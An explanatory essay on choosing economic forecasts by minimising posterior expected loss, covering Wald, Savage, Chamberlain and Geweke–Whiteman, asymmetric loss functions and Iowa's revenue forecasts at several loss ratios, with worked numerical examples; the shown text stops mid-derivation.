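# Choosing economic forecasts by minimising posterior expected loss: the Bayesian decision approach of Chamberlain and of Geweke and Whiteman

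## What it means to treat a forecast as a decision

In the Bayesian decision approach to economic forecasting, a forecaster treats the number to report as a choice with consequences. The forecaster specifies how much loss each possible error would cause, uses a statistical model, prior beliefs and past data to work out how probable each future outcome is, and reports the number with the lowest average loss, weighting outcomes by their probability. Chamberlain's *Econometrics and decision theory* (2000) set out this view for econometrics, and Geweke and Whiteman's *Bayesian Forecasting* (2006) made it a working method for people who forecast regularly.

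Iowa's Revenue Estimating Conference, a three-member panel, has to settle on a single figure for the state's revenue in the coming year, even though its members may well think a wide range of figures is possible. By law, the governor and legislators may not budget more than 99% of that figure, as News From The States (2025) reported. In March 2026 the panel put revenue for fiscal year 2027 at $8,471.6 million, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *LSA General Fund Balance Sheet Update* (2026).

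If the figure is too low, the state ends the year with money it could have spent or left with taxpayers, which is a mild waste. If it is too high, the state has already promised the money and must cut programmes mid-year or draw on savings. The 99% rule gives only a little protection, because one per cent of the 2027 estimate is about $85 million. Iowa Public Radio (2025) reported that in October 2025 the panel found revenue would fall by hundreds of millions of dollars more than it had estimated in March, and that Iowa had to draw further on its reserves. The damage can also fall on people. Lewis and Whiteman (2006), in *Empirical Bayesian density forecasting in Iowa*, recall an early University of Iowa forecast that would have spared the state arbitration with its largest unions and painful layoffs if officials had heeded it.

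Whiteman's institute at the university therefore gave the state several forecasts instead of one. Its December 2005 forecasts of revenue growth for fiscal 2007 all came from the same model and data. The forecast was 3.0% for a reader who thought a shortfall as bad as a surplus of the same size, 2.0% for one who thought the shortfall three times as bad, and 0.8% for one who thought it ten times as bad.

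Which of these forecasts is most accurate depends on how errors are measured, so they are not shaded versions of a single best forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that next year's revenue growth has a 20% chance of being −4%, a 25% chance of being 2%, a 15% chance of being 3% and a 40% chance of being 5%. A forecaster who wants the best chance of being exactly right should answer 5%. If the loss grows with the square of the error, so that large misses count disproportionately, the best answer is the mean, 2.15%. If the loss is simply the size of the miss, the best answer is 3%, and if misses count three times as much when growth falls short of the forecast, it is 2%. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, of three of these answers.

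| Forecast | Shortfalls and surpluses equally costly | Shortfalls three times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.55 | 4.95 |
| 3% | 2.45 | 5.75 |
| 5% | 2.85 | 8.55 |

The probabilities are the same in both columns, so the disagreement comes entirely from the losses. "Most accurate" has no meaning here until somebody says how to weigh a one-point miss in one direction against a six-point miss in the other. A forecaster who reports the mean without comment has implicitly chosen a weighting.

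The textbook chapter *Decision functions* quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1887 credited the idea to Gauss and Laplace. In measurement, the idea is to look for the value that "may most advantageously be assigned", given how frequent and how serious the errors are. Elliott and Timmermann (2008), in *Economic Forecasting*, similarly argue that we can understand the value of forecasts in economics and finance only in relation to the decisions they guide.

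### The vocabulary

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, such as next year's revenue growth. Its probability distribution lists the possible values with their probabilities, as the four outcomes above do. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies. The median, for instance, is the 0.5 quantile. (With only a handful of outcomes one takes the first value at which the accumulated probability reaches the share, which makes the median of the example 3% and the 0.25 quantile 2%.)

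A loss function measures how bad each combination of forecast and outcome is. For example, the loss from a revenue forecast might be three times the gap if revenue falls short of the forecast, and the gap itself if it does not. Economists more often use utility, which measures how good an outcome is. Loss is utility with the sign reversed.

In practice, a forecaster has to build the probabilities we have so far taken as given. The forecaster begins with a model, a mathematical description of how the data arise. In a very simple model, each year's growth equals a long-run average plus a random disturbance. The long-run average is a parameter, a fixed number that nobody observes directly. Suppose for simplicity that it can be only "low" or "high".

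The prior is the forecaster's beliefs about the parameter before seeing the data. Suppose it gives even odds that average growth is low or high. The likelihood is the probability of the data given each value of the parameter. Suppose a weak year, with growth under 3%, has a 60% chance if the average is low and a 20% chance if it is high. After a weak year, Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.30 and 0.10, and rescales these products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the beliefs after combining prior and data, which gives a 75% chance that the average is low and a 25% chance that it is high.

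The budget office, however, wants to know about next year, and the parameter matters only as a step toward that. The predictive distribution is the probability distribution of a future value given the observed data, with the unknown parameters averaged out. If the disturbances in different years are unrelated, the chance that next year is weak too is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%, up from 40% before the weak year. A forecaster who treated the average as known to be low, because that is the more likely value, would put the chance at 60%. The difference can matter a good deal to someone who cares mostly about bad outcomes.

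Statisticians disagree about what such probabilities mean. Frequentists interpret a probability as the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions. They treat a parameter as a fixed unknown with no probability attached to it, and they judge a method by how it would perform over many hypothetical data sets. Bayesians interpret a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a parameter or about a one-time event such as Iowa's revenue in fiscal 2027. The Bayesian interpretation fits the budget problem more naturally. Unlike the frequentist one, though, it raises the questions of whose beliefs these are and why anyone else should act on them.

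### From Wald to Zellner

Abraham Wald, a mathematical statistician at Columbia University, turned the old idea into a theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950), a decision problem arises when someone must choose among several actions and the best choice depends on a probability distribution they do not fully know. One of his first examples is a buyer deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods. The buyer would accept it if the proportion of defective units were low enough, but inspecting every unit costs too much, so they must decide from a sample.

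*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes four components of Wald's model: the available actions, the possible states of the world, a loss for each combination of action and state, and an experiment that yields some evidence about the true state. A decision function, or decision rule, assigns an action to every possible result of the experiment. Wald judged rules by the frequentist standard of risk, which is the average loss over repeated data. As a general way to choose a rule, he proposed the minimax principle, which selects the one with the smallest worst-case risk.

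Wald used prior distributions, but according to Giocoli he treated them as a mathematical convenience and explicitly rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy of probability. Yet he proved a result that connects frequentist and Bayesian choices. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Wald showed that any admissible rule is one a Bayesian would choose under some prior, or under a sequence of priors, and Chamberlain cites the theorem for that reason. A frequentist who uses only admissible rules therefore behaves, in effect, like a Bayesian with an unstated prior.

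Leonard Savage provided the philosophical foundation that Wald had declined to give. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he derived from axioms about consistent preferences that a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility, calculated with their own probabilities. This theory, called subjective expected utility, justifies a forecaster in attaching probabilities to an event that happens only once and averaging losses over them. Savage had meant to rebuild conventional statistics on the theory and, by Giocoli's account, recognised that he had failed. Economists still adopted it as their standard definition of rational choice under uncertainty.

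Econometricians were slower to change their practice. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had distinguished modelling for science from modelling for decisions as early as 1943, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), and he knew and admired Wald's work. But the field did not embrace statistical decision theory, according to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019). Researchers kept estimating parameters and citing the good properties of their estimates in very large samples, but those properties are not a firm basis for using the estimates in a decision.

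In his textbook *An Introduction to Bayesian Inference in Econometrics* (1971), Arnold Zellner worked out posterior distributions for the regression models that economists were already using, so that they could apply Bayes's rule without deriving everything again. The Iowa forecasts that Lewis and Whiteman describe, produced from 1990 onwards, use a posterior taken from that book. In an interview published as *ET Interview* (Graham, Hirano and Imbens, 2021), Chamberlain recalled that his thesis adviser, Zvi Griliches, believed Bayesian answers would be the right ones but was put off by Zellner and doubted whether the approach was much help in empirical work.

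### Chamberlain, Geweke and Whiteman

Chamberlain (1948–2020) spent most of his career at Harvard and made his name with methods for data that follow the same people over time. He became interested in decision theory in the mid-1990s. Colleagues wrote in Harvard University's *Gary Edward Chamberlain, 71* (2021) that he saw the decision theorist as a consultant who recommends estimators to applied economists. In the interview, he similarly described himself as an adviser to, for example, a patient and a physician who must choose a treatment. His advice was about how to decide well, which he kept separate from the study of how people actually decide. When a seminar audience objected that real people do not choose like this, he replied that his decision maker had read Savage and was persuaded.

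Chamberlain's 2000 paper opens with an investor who must divide money between two assets. If the investor knows his utility function and has a complete probability distribution for past data and future returns, an econometrician can do little for him beyond the arithmetic. Chamberlain asks what the econometrician should recommend to an investor who can say only that his beliefs lie somewhere in a set of plausible distributions. This investor could narrow the set by thinking harder or consulting others, but that takes effort.

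Chamberlain sought a decision rule that would perform nearly as well on average as the best possible rule, whichever distribution in the set was right. He derived such rules with Bayesian methods and a deliberately rough prior, then checked their average performance over repeated data, which is a frequentist standard. The set can represent either beliefs the investor might hold or processes that might have generated the data. The check applies under both readings, and a rule that passes it can also serve several clients with different beliefs. Chamberlain conceded that the investor has already seen one particular data set when he decides, so good performance averaged over all the others supports the rule only indirectly. His main application concerns a person forecasting his own earnings from his own history and the histories of other workers.

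Geweke earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 1975, according to the University of Washington, whose economics department he joined in 2015. He overlapped with Chamberlain at Wisconsin for about a year and was at the University of Iowa by 2006. Whiteman, who also earned his doctorate at Minnesota, had taught at Iowa since 1980 and advised the state's Department of Management, according to Penn State, where he was a business school dean from 2012 to 2024. He directed Iowa's Institute for Economic Research in 1990–97, 2003–06 and 2009–12, according to Poets&Quants' *New Dean for Penn State's Smeal B-School* (2012).

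In the opening chapter of the first volume of the *Handbook of Economic Forecasting*, Geweke and Whiteman assume a forecaster who is willing to commit to a model and a prior, or to several weighted models, and explain the whole process of making a forecast. Their central observation is that Bayesians can treat future values the same way they treat any other unknown quantity. The forecaster draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, uses the model with those values to simulate a possible future, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulated futures together approximate the predictive distribution, and the forecaster picks the number with the lowest average loss across them. Earlier Bayesians had to choose models and priors partly to keep the algebra manageable. Fast computers removed most of that constraint, and much of the chapter covers the simulation methods that made this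 possible.

Geweke and Whiteman also reported on two long-running forecasting operations, one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and one that produced revenue forecasts in Iowa. Whiteman had directed the institute that produced the Iowa forecasts, so the account of them comes from someone who helped make them.

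## Finding the forecast with the lowest expected loss

Under one condition, a forecaster who picks the number with the lowest expected loss given the observed data is also following the best decision rule across all the data sets that could have occurred. The approach rests on this equivalence, which Chamberlain (2000) derives from the problem of an investor with two assets.

### The investor's problem

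The investor has watched the returns on both assets up to today, along with some other variables that he thinks help to predict returns. Write Z for all this information before he sees it, and z for the values he actually sees. He puts a share *a* of one unit of money into asset one and the rest into asset two, then leaves the portfolio alone until a fixed later date. Write W for the returns over that period, which he does not know when he chooses, and w for one particular outcome. If a return means the amount to which one unit of money grows in a period, his final wealth is

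h(w, a) = a × (product of asset one's future returns) + (1 − a) × (product of asset two's future returns).

The utility he gets from this wealth is m(w, a). His beliefs are a joint distribution Q, which assigns a probability to every combination of a past z and a future w. A decision rule d assigns a share d(z) to every past he could have seen. He wants the rule with the highest expected utility under Q.

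Chamberlain's argument removes the need to compare whole rules, including what they prescribe after pasts that never happened. That comparison looks much harder than choosing one share.

### From many rules to one choice

The argument is easier to follow when only two histories are possible. Suppose a budget office wants to forecast next year's growth, which can be only 4% or 0%. The economy is in either a strong state, where the probability of 4% growth is 0.8, or a weak state, where it is 0.3. The state stays the same from year to year, and given the state, growth is independent across years. The office cannot observe the state and gives each a prior probability of one half.

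Here Z is last year's growth and W is the coming year's. The office calculates Q by averaging over the two states. For instance, the probability of 4% growth in both years is ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.365.

| | Coming year 4% | Coming year 0% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year 4% | 0.365 | 0.185 | 0.55 |
| Last year 0% | 0.185 | 0.265 | 0.45 |

The totals on the right are the marginal distribution of Z, written Q₁, which gives the probability of each past on its own. Dividing a row by its total gives the conditional predictive distribution of W, written Q₂(w | z). After a 4% year, the probability of another 4% year is 0.365 / 0.55, or 0.664. After a 0% year, the probability of a 4% year is 0.411.

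Using Bayes's rule to update the probabilities of the states gives the same numbers. After a 4% year, the posterior probability of the strong state is 0.4 / 0.55, or 0.727, and 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 again gives 0.664.

Every joint distribution splits in this way, so the investor can write the expected utility of a rule as

E[m(W, d(Z))] = Σ_z Q₁(z) × { Σ_w m(w, d(z)) Q₂(w | z) }.

The expression in braces is the expected utility after one particular past z. It depends on the rule only through d(z), the action that the rule assigns to that past, so changing the action for some other past leaves it alone. It also cannot exceed the value it takes at the best action for z. The weights Q₁(z) do not depend on the rule at all. The total is therefore as large as possible when the rule takes the best action after each past separately:

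d(z) = the action a that maximises Σ_w m(w, a) Q₂(w | z).

Once the investor has seen z, he needs Q₂ only for that z. He can ignore every other row of the table and doesn't have to work out what he would have done after a different past.

Choosing a forecast separately for each possible past takes far less work than comparing every rule. With one year of data and two candidate forecasts, the budget office has four rules to compare. With ten years of data there are 1,024 possible pasts, and the number of rules has 309 digits. Lim (2026) makes the general point in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that choosing an action for each data set is typically simpler than searching directly over functions.

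### The forecasting version

To turn the investor into a forecaster, replace the share with a number x to report, and utility with loss. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, treats forecasting with a single number as the decision problem in which the possible actions are the possible outcomes themselves. The best forecast is the x that minimises

∫ L(x, y) p(y | data) dy,

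where L(x, y) is the loss from reporting x when the outcome turns out to be y, and p(y | data) is the predictive density. This integral is the posterior expected loss. When there are only a few possible outcomes, it is a sum.

Suppose that the budget office's loss is one unit per point of error in either direction, and that last year's growth was 4%. A forecast of 4% is wrong by four points with probability 0.336, so its expected loss is 1.35. A forecast of 0% is wrong by four points with probability 0.664, so its expected loss is 2.65. Forecasts between 0% and 4% have expected losses between these two values (1.67 for a forecast of 3%, for example), so the office should report 4%.

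If the loss per point of over-prediction is three times as large, the expected loss of forecasting 4% triples to 4.04. The expected loss of forecasting 0% stays at 2.65, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high. The best forecast is now 0%, even though the office still thinks 4% growth is about twice as likely as none.

With these losses, the office should forecast 4% only if the probability of 4% growth is above 0.75. Two good years in a row raise the probability only to 0.738, but a third takes it to 0.775, so the office should then forecast 4%.

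Gneiting notes that a best forecast exists in most practical cases, but not always, and that it need not be unique. For example, if the two outcomes were equally likely and the loss were the same for errors in either direction, every number from 0 to 4 would have an expected loss of 2, and the office could report any of them.

### From losses on outcomes to losses on parameters

Statistical theory usually attaches losses to unknown parameters, and so far the losses here depend on a future outcome. Chamberlain connects the two. For each value of the parameter θ, he averages the loss over the outcomes that the model implies for that value:

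L(θ, z, x) = ∫ L(x, y) p(y | θ, z) dy.

The result is the loss the forecaster should expect from reporting x if θ were the true value. It also depends on the data z, because in many models last year's outcome affects the next one even when the parameters are known. The budget example is simpler, since last year's growth matters only as evidence about the state.

With equal costs, forecasting 4 has an expected loss of 0.80 in the strong state and 2.80 in the weak one. Forecasting 0 has an expected loss of 3.20 in the strong state and 1.20 in the weak one. Weighting these by the posterior probabilities 0.727 and 0.273 gives 1.35 for a forecast of 4 and 2.65 for a forecast of 0, as before. The two calculations must agree because the predictive distribution is an average over the posterior, as Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022) note in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*.

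The rule that minimises posterior expected loss after every data set is the Bayes decision rule for the chosen prior. Many authors, including Chamberlain, call it the Bayes rule, which is easily confused with Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. Chamberlain's framework uses a parametric model only to construct Q.

A common shortcut is to estimate the parameters and then forecast as if the estimates were the true values, which produces a plug-in forecast. After a 4% year, the strong state is better supported than the weak one, so a plug-in forecaster takes the probability of 4% growth to be 0.8. With over-prediction penalised three times as heavily as under-prediction, this forecaster expects a loss of 2.40 from reporting 4 and 3.20 from reporting 0, and so reports 4. Averaged over both states, the expected loss from reporting 4 is 4.04, and the best choice was 0. The plug-in forecaster goes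 wrong by ignoring the 27% chance that the economy is weak, the state in which most over-predictions would occur.

According to *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Haavelmo doubted in 1944 that it was efficient to estimate the distribution of a variable first and then derive a prediction formula from the estimate. Following Wald, he proposed choosing the formula directly by its risk, but he expected the algebra to be laborious and did not carry the idea through.

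### Risk and Bayes risk

Wald's risk, the average loss of a rule over repeated data, depends on which process generates the data and the outcome. In the example, each state is one such process. Consider the rule "repeat last year", which forecasts 4 after a 4% year and 0 after a 0% year. In the strong state, the outcome differs from last year's with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and each miss is four points. If each point of error adds one unit of loss in either direction, the risk is 0.32 × 4 = 1.28. The same calculation for the weak state gives 1.68.

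Bayes risk is the average of these risks, weighted by the prior. The table gives it for all four rules that choose between 4 and 0.

| Rule | Risk in the strong state | Risk in the weak state | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last year | 1.28 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Always 4 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| Always 0 | 3.20 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Opposite of last year | 2.72 | 2.32 | 2.52 |

No rule has the lowest risk in both states. Always forecasting 4 is best if the economy is strong, and always forecasting 0 is best if it is weak. Haavelmo recognised that this is the normal situation in prediction, and suggested discarding the inadmissible rules and choosing the one with the smallest worst-case risk from the rest. The Bayesian instead averages each rule's risk across the two states, using the prior probabilities as weights, and "repeat last year" has the lowest average risk, at 1.48.

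The office would have reached the same rule without computing any risks. After a 4% year the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 4, with a loss of 1.35, and after a 0% year it is 0, with a loss of 1.64. Weighting these two losses by the probabilities of a 4% year and a 0% year, 0.55 and 0.45, also gives 1.48.

Lim states the general result behind this. By Fubini's theorem, averaging a rule's loss first over data sets and then over parameters gives the same number as averaging first over parameters, given the data, and then over data sets. A rule therefore minimises Bayes risk if and only if it minimises posterior expected loss at every data set, except possibly some that together have probability zero.

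If the loss from over-prediction is three times as large, the Bayes decision rule changes to always forecasting 0, because 0 has the lower posterior expected loss after either kind of year. This rule has a Bayes risk of 2.20, compared with 2.96 for "repeat last year", which is also what the plug-in forecaster would do.

Chamberlain treats risk and Bayes risk as essentially the same kind of quantity, the average loss of a rule under a joint distribution of data and outcome. For Bayes risk, that distribution is a mixture over parameter values. Ordinary risk is the special case in which the mixture puts all its weight on one value.

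### Exact optimality in small samples

If Q, the forecaster's own distribution, is also the data-generating process, then risk is average loss under Q. The Bayes decision rule minimises that average by construction, so it has the lowest risk. Chamberlain stresses that this frequentist property is exact and does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

Suppose the example covers a long list of economies, half of them strong and half weak, each observed for one year and then forecast for the next. By the law of large numbers, a forecaster who repeats last year's figure for each economy will have an average loss close to 1.48. No other rule that uses only last year's growth has a lower long-run average. The long run here means a growing number of economies, with each forecast still based on a single observation.

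The guarantee depends on the half-and-half mixture being right. If every economy on the list were strong, always forecasting 4 would have a risk of 0.80, compared with 1.28 for repeating last year. Chamberlain uses simulations to examine how much harm a wrong Q does.

### The condition on the set of rules

Chamberlain states that his argument relies on leaving the form of the decision rule unrestricted. He finds the best action separately for each possible set of past observations, so the forecaster must be free to combine those actions into one rule.

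Suppose the budget office must choose one figure before it sees last year's growth and cannot revise it. Only "always 4" and "always 0" remain, and with equal costs "always 4" is better, with a Bayes risk of 1.80. If last year's growth then turns out to be 0%, the office's forecast of 4 has an expected loss of 2.36, compared with 1.64 for a forecast of 0. The best permitted rule therefore prescribes a forecast that the office would reject after seeing the data. Econometricians impose the same type of restriction when they consider only forecasts that are linear in the data.

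The condition is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, assume only that the set of rules is closed under "pasting", meaning that if two rules are available, so is any rule that follows one of them for some data sets and the other for the rest. The office that must commit in advance violates this condition, because it cannot switch between "always 4" and "always 0" depending on the data. A law capping forecasts at 3% would satisfy it, since the cap is the same whatever the data. The office would still minimise expected loss given the data it saw, but only among forecasts of 3% or less.

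The same reasoning extends to a series of decisions. In his review *Robust Decision Theory and Econometrics*, Chamberlain (2020) considers an investor who can change the portfolio once, after seeing the first period's return. A risky asset has either a high or a low return in each period, and the investor does not know the probability of a high one. With a uniform prior on that probability, a special case of the family Chamberlain uses, the chance of a high return is one half at the start. It rises to two thirds after a high return and falls to one third after a low one. The investor finds the best share to hold in the risky asset in the second period for each possible first return, then chooses the first-period share taking those later choices into account.

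### Before and after the data

Minimising Bayes risk and minimising posterior expected loss yield the same forecasts, but the statistician James Berger thinks it matters which of them a forecaster has in mind. In a 1985 textbook that *Econometrics For Decision Making* quotes, he argues that one should condition on what is known and average over what is unknown. From that point of view, wanting to minimise an average over data sets that did not occur is "rather bizarre".

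Charles Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, finds this too enthusiastic. He first objects that some decisions, such as how large a sample to collect, come before the data, and these require averaging over possible data sets.

The budget example shows what he means. Without last year's figure, the office would forecast 4 and expect a loss of 1.80, but with the figure it expects a loss of 1.48. The figure is therefore worth up to 0.32 points of loss, and the office has to work that out before seeing it. If over-prediction is penalised three times as heavily, the figure is worth nothing, because the office will forecast 0 whatever it learns. Manski seems right on this point, but his objection does not affect the forecast once the data have arrived.

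His second, more fundamental objection is that conditioning on the data gives a usable answer only to someone who can state a credible prior, and he doubts that people making real decisions usually can.

A forecaster who works with several priors at once also loses the equivalence between choosing a rule in advance and choosing a forecast after seeing the data. Lim and Park point out that a rule chosen in advance for its worst-case performance over a set of priors is generally no longer the best choice once the forecaster has seen the data and updated every prior in the set. Chamberlain never gave up the single distribution as an ideal. In the 2020 review he called expected utility the correct normative framework for decisions under uncertainty, while granting that investors may doubt the predictive distribution they put into it.

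## Stating what forecast errors cost

For the most common loss functions, the forecast that minimises posterior expected loss is a familiar summary of the predictive distribution, such as its mean or one of its quantiles. A client can therefore compare loss functions by considering what each summary would mean for the decision, without evaluating an integral.

Clive Granger argued in 1969 that forecast errors in business and economics seldom have symmetric costs. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, retells his two examples, both about banks. A bank that over-predicts its business buys a computer that is too large and expensive, and one that under-predicts it buys a computer that cannot handle all the accounts. A bank that issues shares for a firm may have to buy them itself if it sets the price too high, while too low a price reduces what the issue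 earns. Yet Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, observe that the vast majority of empirical forecasting studies assume squared-error loss and give little attention to whether it suits the decision at hand.

### The number each loss leads to

Squared error leads to the mean. Let M be the mean of the predictive distribution, x the forecast and y the outcome. Then

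E[(y − x)²] = E[(y − M)²] + (M − x)².

The cross term, 2(M − x)E[y − M], is zero because y − M averages zero and M − x is fixed once the data are known. The forecaster cannot change E[(y − M)²], the variance of the outcome, but can reduce (M − x)² to zero by reporting M.

Now suppose the loss is linear but has different slopes on the two sides. Each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs c₁, and each point by which it falls short costs c₂. With p(y) as the predictive density, the expected loss is

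c₁ ∫ₓ^∞ (y − x) p(y) dy + c₂ ∫₋∞ˣ (x − y) p(y) dy.

Write F(x) for the predictive probability that the outcome is at or below x. A slightly higher forecast saves c₁ per point when the outcome lies above it, which has probability 1 − F(x), and costs an extra c₂ per point when the outcome lies below it. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore −c₁[1 − F(x)] + c₂F(x), and it equals zero when

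F(x) = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The second derivative of expected loss, (c₁ + c₂)p(x), is never negative, so the forecast that sets the first derivative to zero minimises expected loss. Chamberlain gives the best forecast as the c₁/(c₁ + c₂) quantile of the predictive distribution. He suggests this loss for forecasters who do not want to commit to a specific utility function. When the slopes are equal, the loss is proportional to absolute error and the best forecast is the median.

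Lewis and Whiteman write the same loss with a single number, d. Each point of surplus adds a loss of 1 and each point of shortfall adds a loss of d, so c₁ = 1, c₂ = d and the best forecast is the 1/(1 + d) quantile. One number is enough because the quantile depends only on the ratio of c₁ to c₂.

Officials can also use the formula to state their loss as the chance of a shortfall they accept. That chance is the quantile, so d = 3 means accepting one chance in four and d = 9 one in ten. Officials who cannot say how many times worse a shortfall is than a surplus may still know how often the state could cope with a shortfall.

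An all-or-nothing loss function assigns the same loss to every miss larger than some tolerance δ and no loss to smaller ones. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of width 2δ that holds the most probability. According to *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019), this midpoint approaches the mode, the peak of the density, as δ shrinks to zero, provided the distribution has a single well-defined mode. The mode appears only in this limit, because at a tolerance of exactly zero every forecast of a continuous outcome is wrong with probability one, so all forecasts have the same expected loss.

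The exponential-linear loss, or linex, rises roughly exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly for errors in the other. For an error e = y − x, it is b[exp(ae) − ae − 1], where a sets the direction and degree of the asymmetry and b is only a scale. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives E[exp(a(y − x))] = 1. If the predictive distribution is normal with mean M and variance σ², the left side equals exp(a(M − x) + a²σ²/2), so the best forecast is

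x = M + aσ²/2.

A positive a makes under-prediction the expensive error and puts the forecast above the mean. A budget office would choose a negative a.

A loss can also square the errors but weight over-forecasts and under-forecasts differently, as the asymmetric quadratic loss in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) does. The resulting forecast is an expectile, which depends on the average size of the misses on each side, whereas a quantile depends only on how often they occur. The table compares the losses for revenue growth, using a normal predictive distribution with a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

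| Loss | Best forecast in general | Forecast in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 3.0% |
| Absolute error | Median | 3.0% |
| All-or-nothing, tiny tolerance | Mode | 3.0% |
| Linear, shortfalls three times as costly | 0.25 quantile | 2.0% |
| Squared, shortfalls three times as costly | 0.25 expectile | 2.3% |
| Linex with a = −1 | Mean minus half the variance (normal case) | 1.9% |

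The mean, median and mode agree here because a normal distribution is symmetric with a single peak. They differed in the four-outcome example near the start, at 2.15%, 3% and 5%. The choice among symmetric losses therefore matters when the distribution is lopsided, while an asymmetric loss changes the forecast even when the distribution is symmetric.

How far the best forecast moves from the mean depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. With some losses, including the linear loss, rescaling every error multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Clements reports that for these losses the best forecast differs from the mean by a constant times the standard deviation, provided the predictive distribution changes only in centre and spread. Under linex loss and normality, the difference grows with the variance instead. In December 2004, the Iowa forecasts had standard deviations of 1.3 points for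 the current fiscal year and 1.9 for the next. If both distributions are treated as normal, a 3-to-1 linear loss lowers the forecasts by 0.9 and 1.3 points, and linex loss with a = −1 lowers them by 0.8 and 1.8.

Granger had recommended adding a constant to the mean, which is enough only if the spread of possible outcomes stays the same. Forecasts adjusted in this way have errors that do not average zero. Under many tests of rationality, such errors are evidence against the forecaster, but minimising an asymmetric loss requires them.

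### Ten forecasts from one distribution

Since the early 1990s, the University of Iowa's Institute for Economic Research has reported forecasts for every whole value of d from 1 to 10. The table shows the December 2005 forecasts and, next to the fiscal 2007 column, the quantiles of the normal distribution above. All figures are percentage growth in revenue.

| d | Accepted chance of a shortfall | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2007 | Normal (3.0, 1.5) | Fiscal 2008 |
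|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 14% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 13% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 11% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Officials can use the table without a precise value of d. For fiscal 2007, moving from d = 1 to d = 3 lowers the forecast by one point, but the forecasts for d = 6 to d = 10 lie within 0.3 points of each other. Officials mainly need to judge whether a shortfall is about as bad as a surplus, a few times worse or many times worse.

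The normal distribution matches the fiscal 2007 forecasts at d = 1 and d = 3 but gives 1.1% at d = 9, where the institute reported 0.9%. This suggests that the institute's distribution has a somewhat heavier lower tail, with more probability on very weak growth. Averaging over unknown parameters, especially an unknown variance, tends to produce such tails.

Rounding does not explain the whole gap. Even after allowing for the institute's rounding to a tenth of a point, the closest normal distribution gives 1.3% at d = 6, where the institute had 1.1%. The other years do not show the same pattern: normal distributions fitted in the same way to fiscal 2006 and 2008 give 1.8% and 1.9% at d = 9, slightly below the reported 1.9% and 2.0%. The evidence for a heavy tail is therefore modest, and it concerns only the lower tail, because the table covers only the lower half of each distribution. The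 0.2-point difference is small but not trivial for a cautious client, since it comes to about $17 million at the state's estimated revenue for fiscal 2027.

Iowa's 99% rule complicates the choice of d. Suppose the panel adopts the 3-to-1 forecast of 2.0% and the legislature spends up to the limit. The budget is then 99% of 1.02 times the previous year's revenue, an increase of only about 1.0%. The table gives that figure for d = 7 and d = 8, so the chance that revenue fails to cover the budget is about one in eight rather than one in four. An official who had the budget in mind when naming a ratio of three would get a much more cautious budget than intended. The loss function has to measure the consequences of the decision based on the forecast, here the budget, and these can differ a good deal from the consequences of missing the published figure.

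### Deriving a loss from a decision

Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, start from the user's decision problem and work out the loss from there. Let U(y, a) be the user's utility when the outcome is y and the action is a, and let a(x) be the action that would be best if the outcome were certain to be x. The loss from relying on a forecast of x when the outcome is y is the utility that the user gives up:

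L(x, y) = U(y, a(y)) − U(y, a(x)).

This loss is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is exactly right. The forecast affects the loss only through U(y, a(x)), so minimising expected loss means choosing the forecast whose action has the highest expected utility.

As an invented example, take a household that must decide how much to spend this year before it knows how much money it will have over two years. The total will be either $50,000 or $100,000, with equal probability, and whatever the household does not spend this year it will spend next year. Its utility is the sum of the logarithms of spending in the two years. If it knew the total, it would spend half each year, so a forecast of x leads it to spend x/2 now. Substituting into the formula gives

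L(x, y) = −log(1 − ((x − y)/y)²)

as long as x is less than twice y.

A forecast of $75,000, the mean, is off by $25,000 whether the household turns out to have $50,000 or $100,000. The loss is 0.29 in the first case, where the household has already spent $37,500 and must live on $12,500 next year, and 0.06 in the second. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is about $61,000, well below the mean, because an error of a given size causes a larger loss when the household has less money. For any given total, over-predicting and under-predicting by the same amount cause the same loss.

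Squared error would rule this out. If L(x, y) = k(x − y)², the definition of the loss implies

U(y, a(x)) = U(y, a(y)) − k(x − y)².

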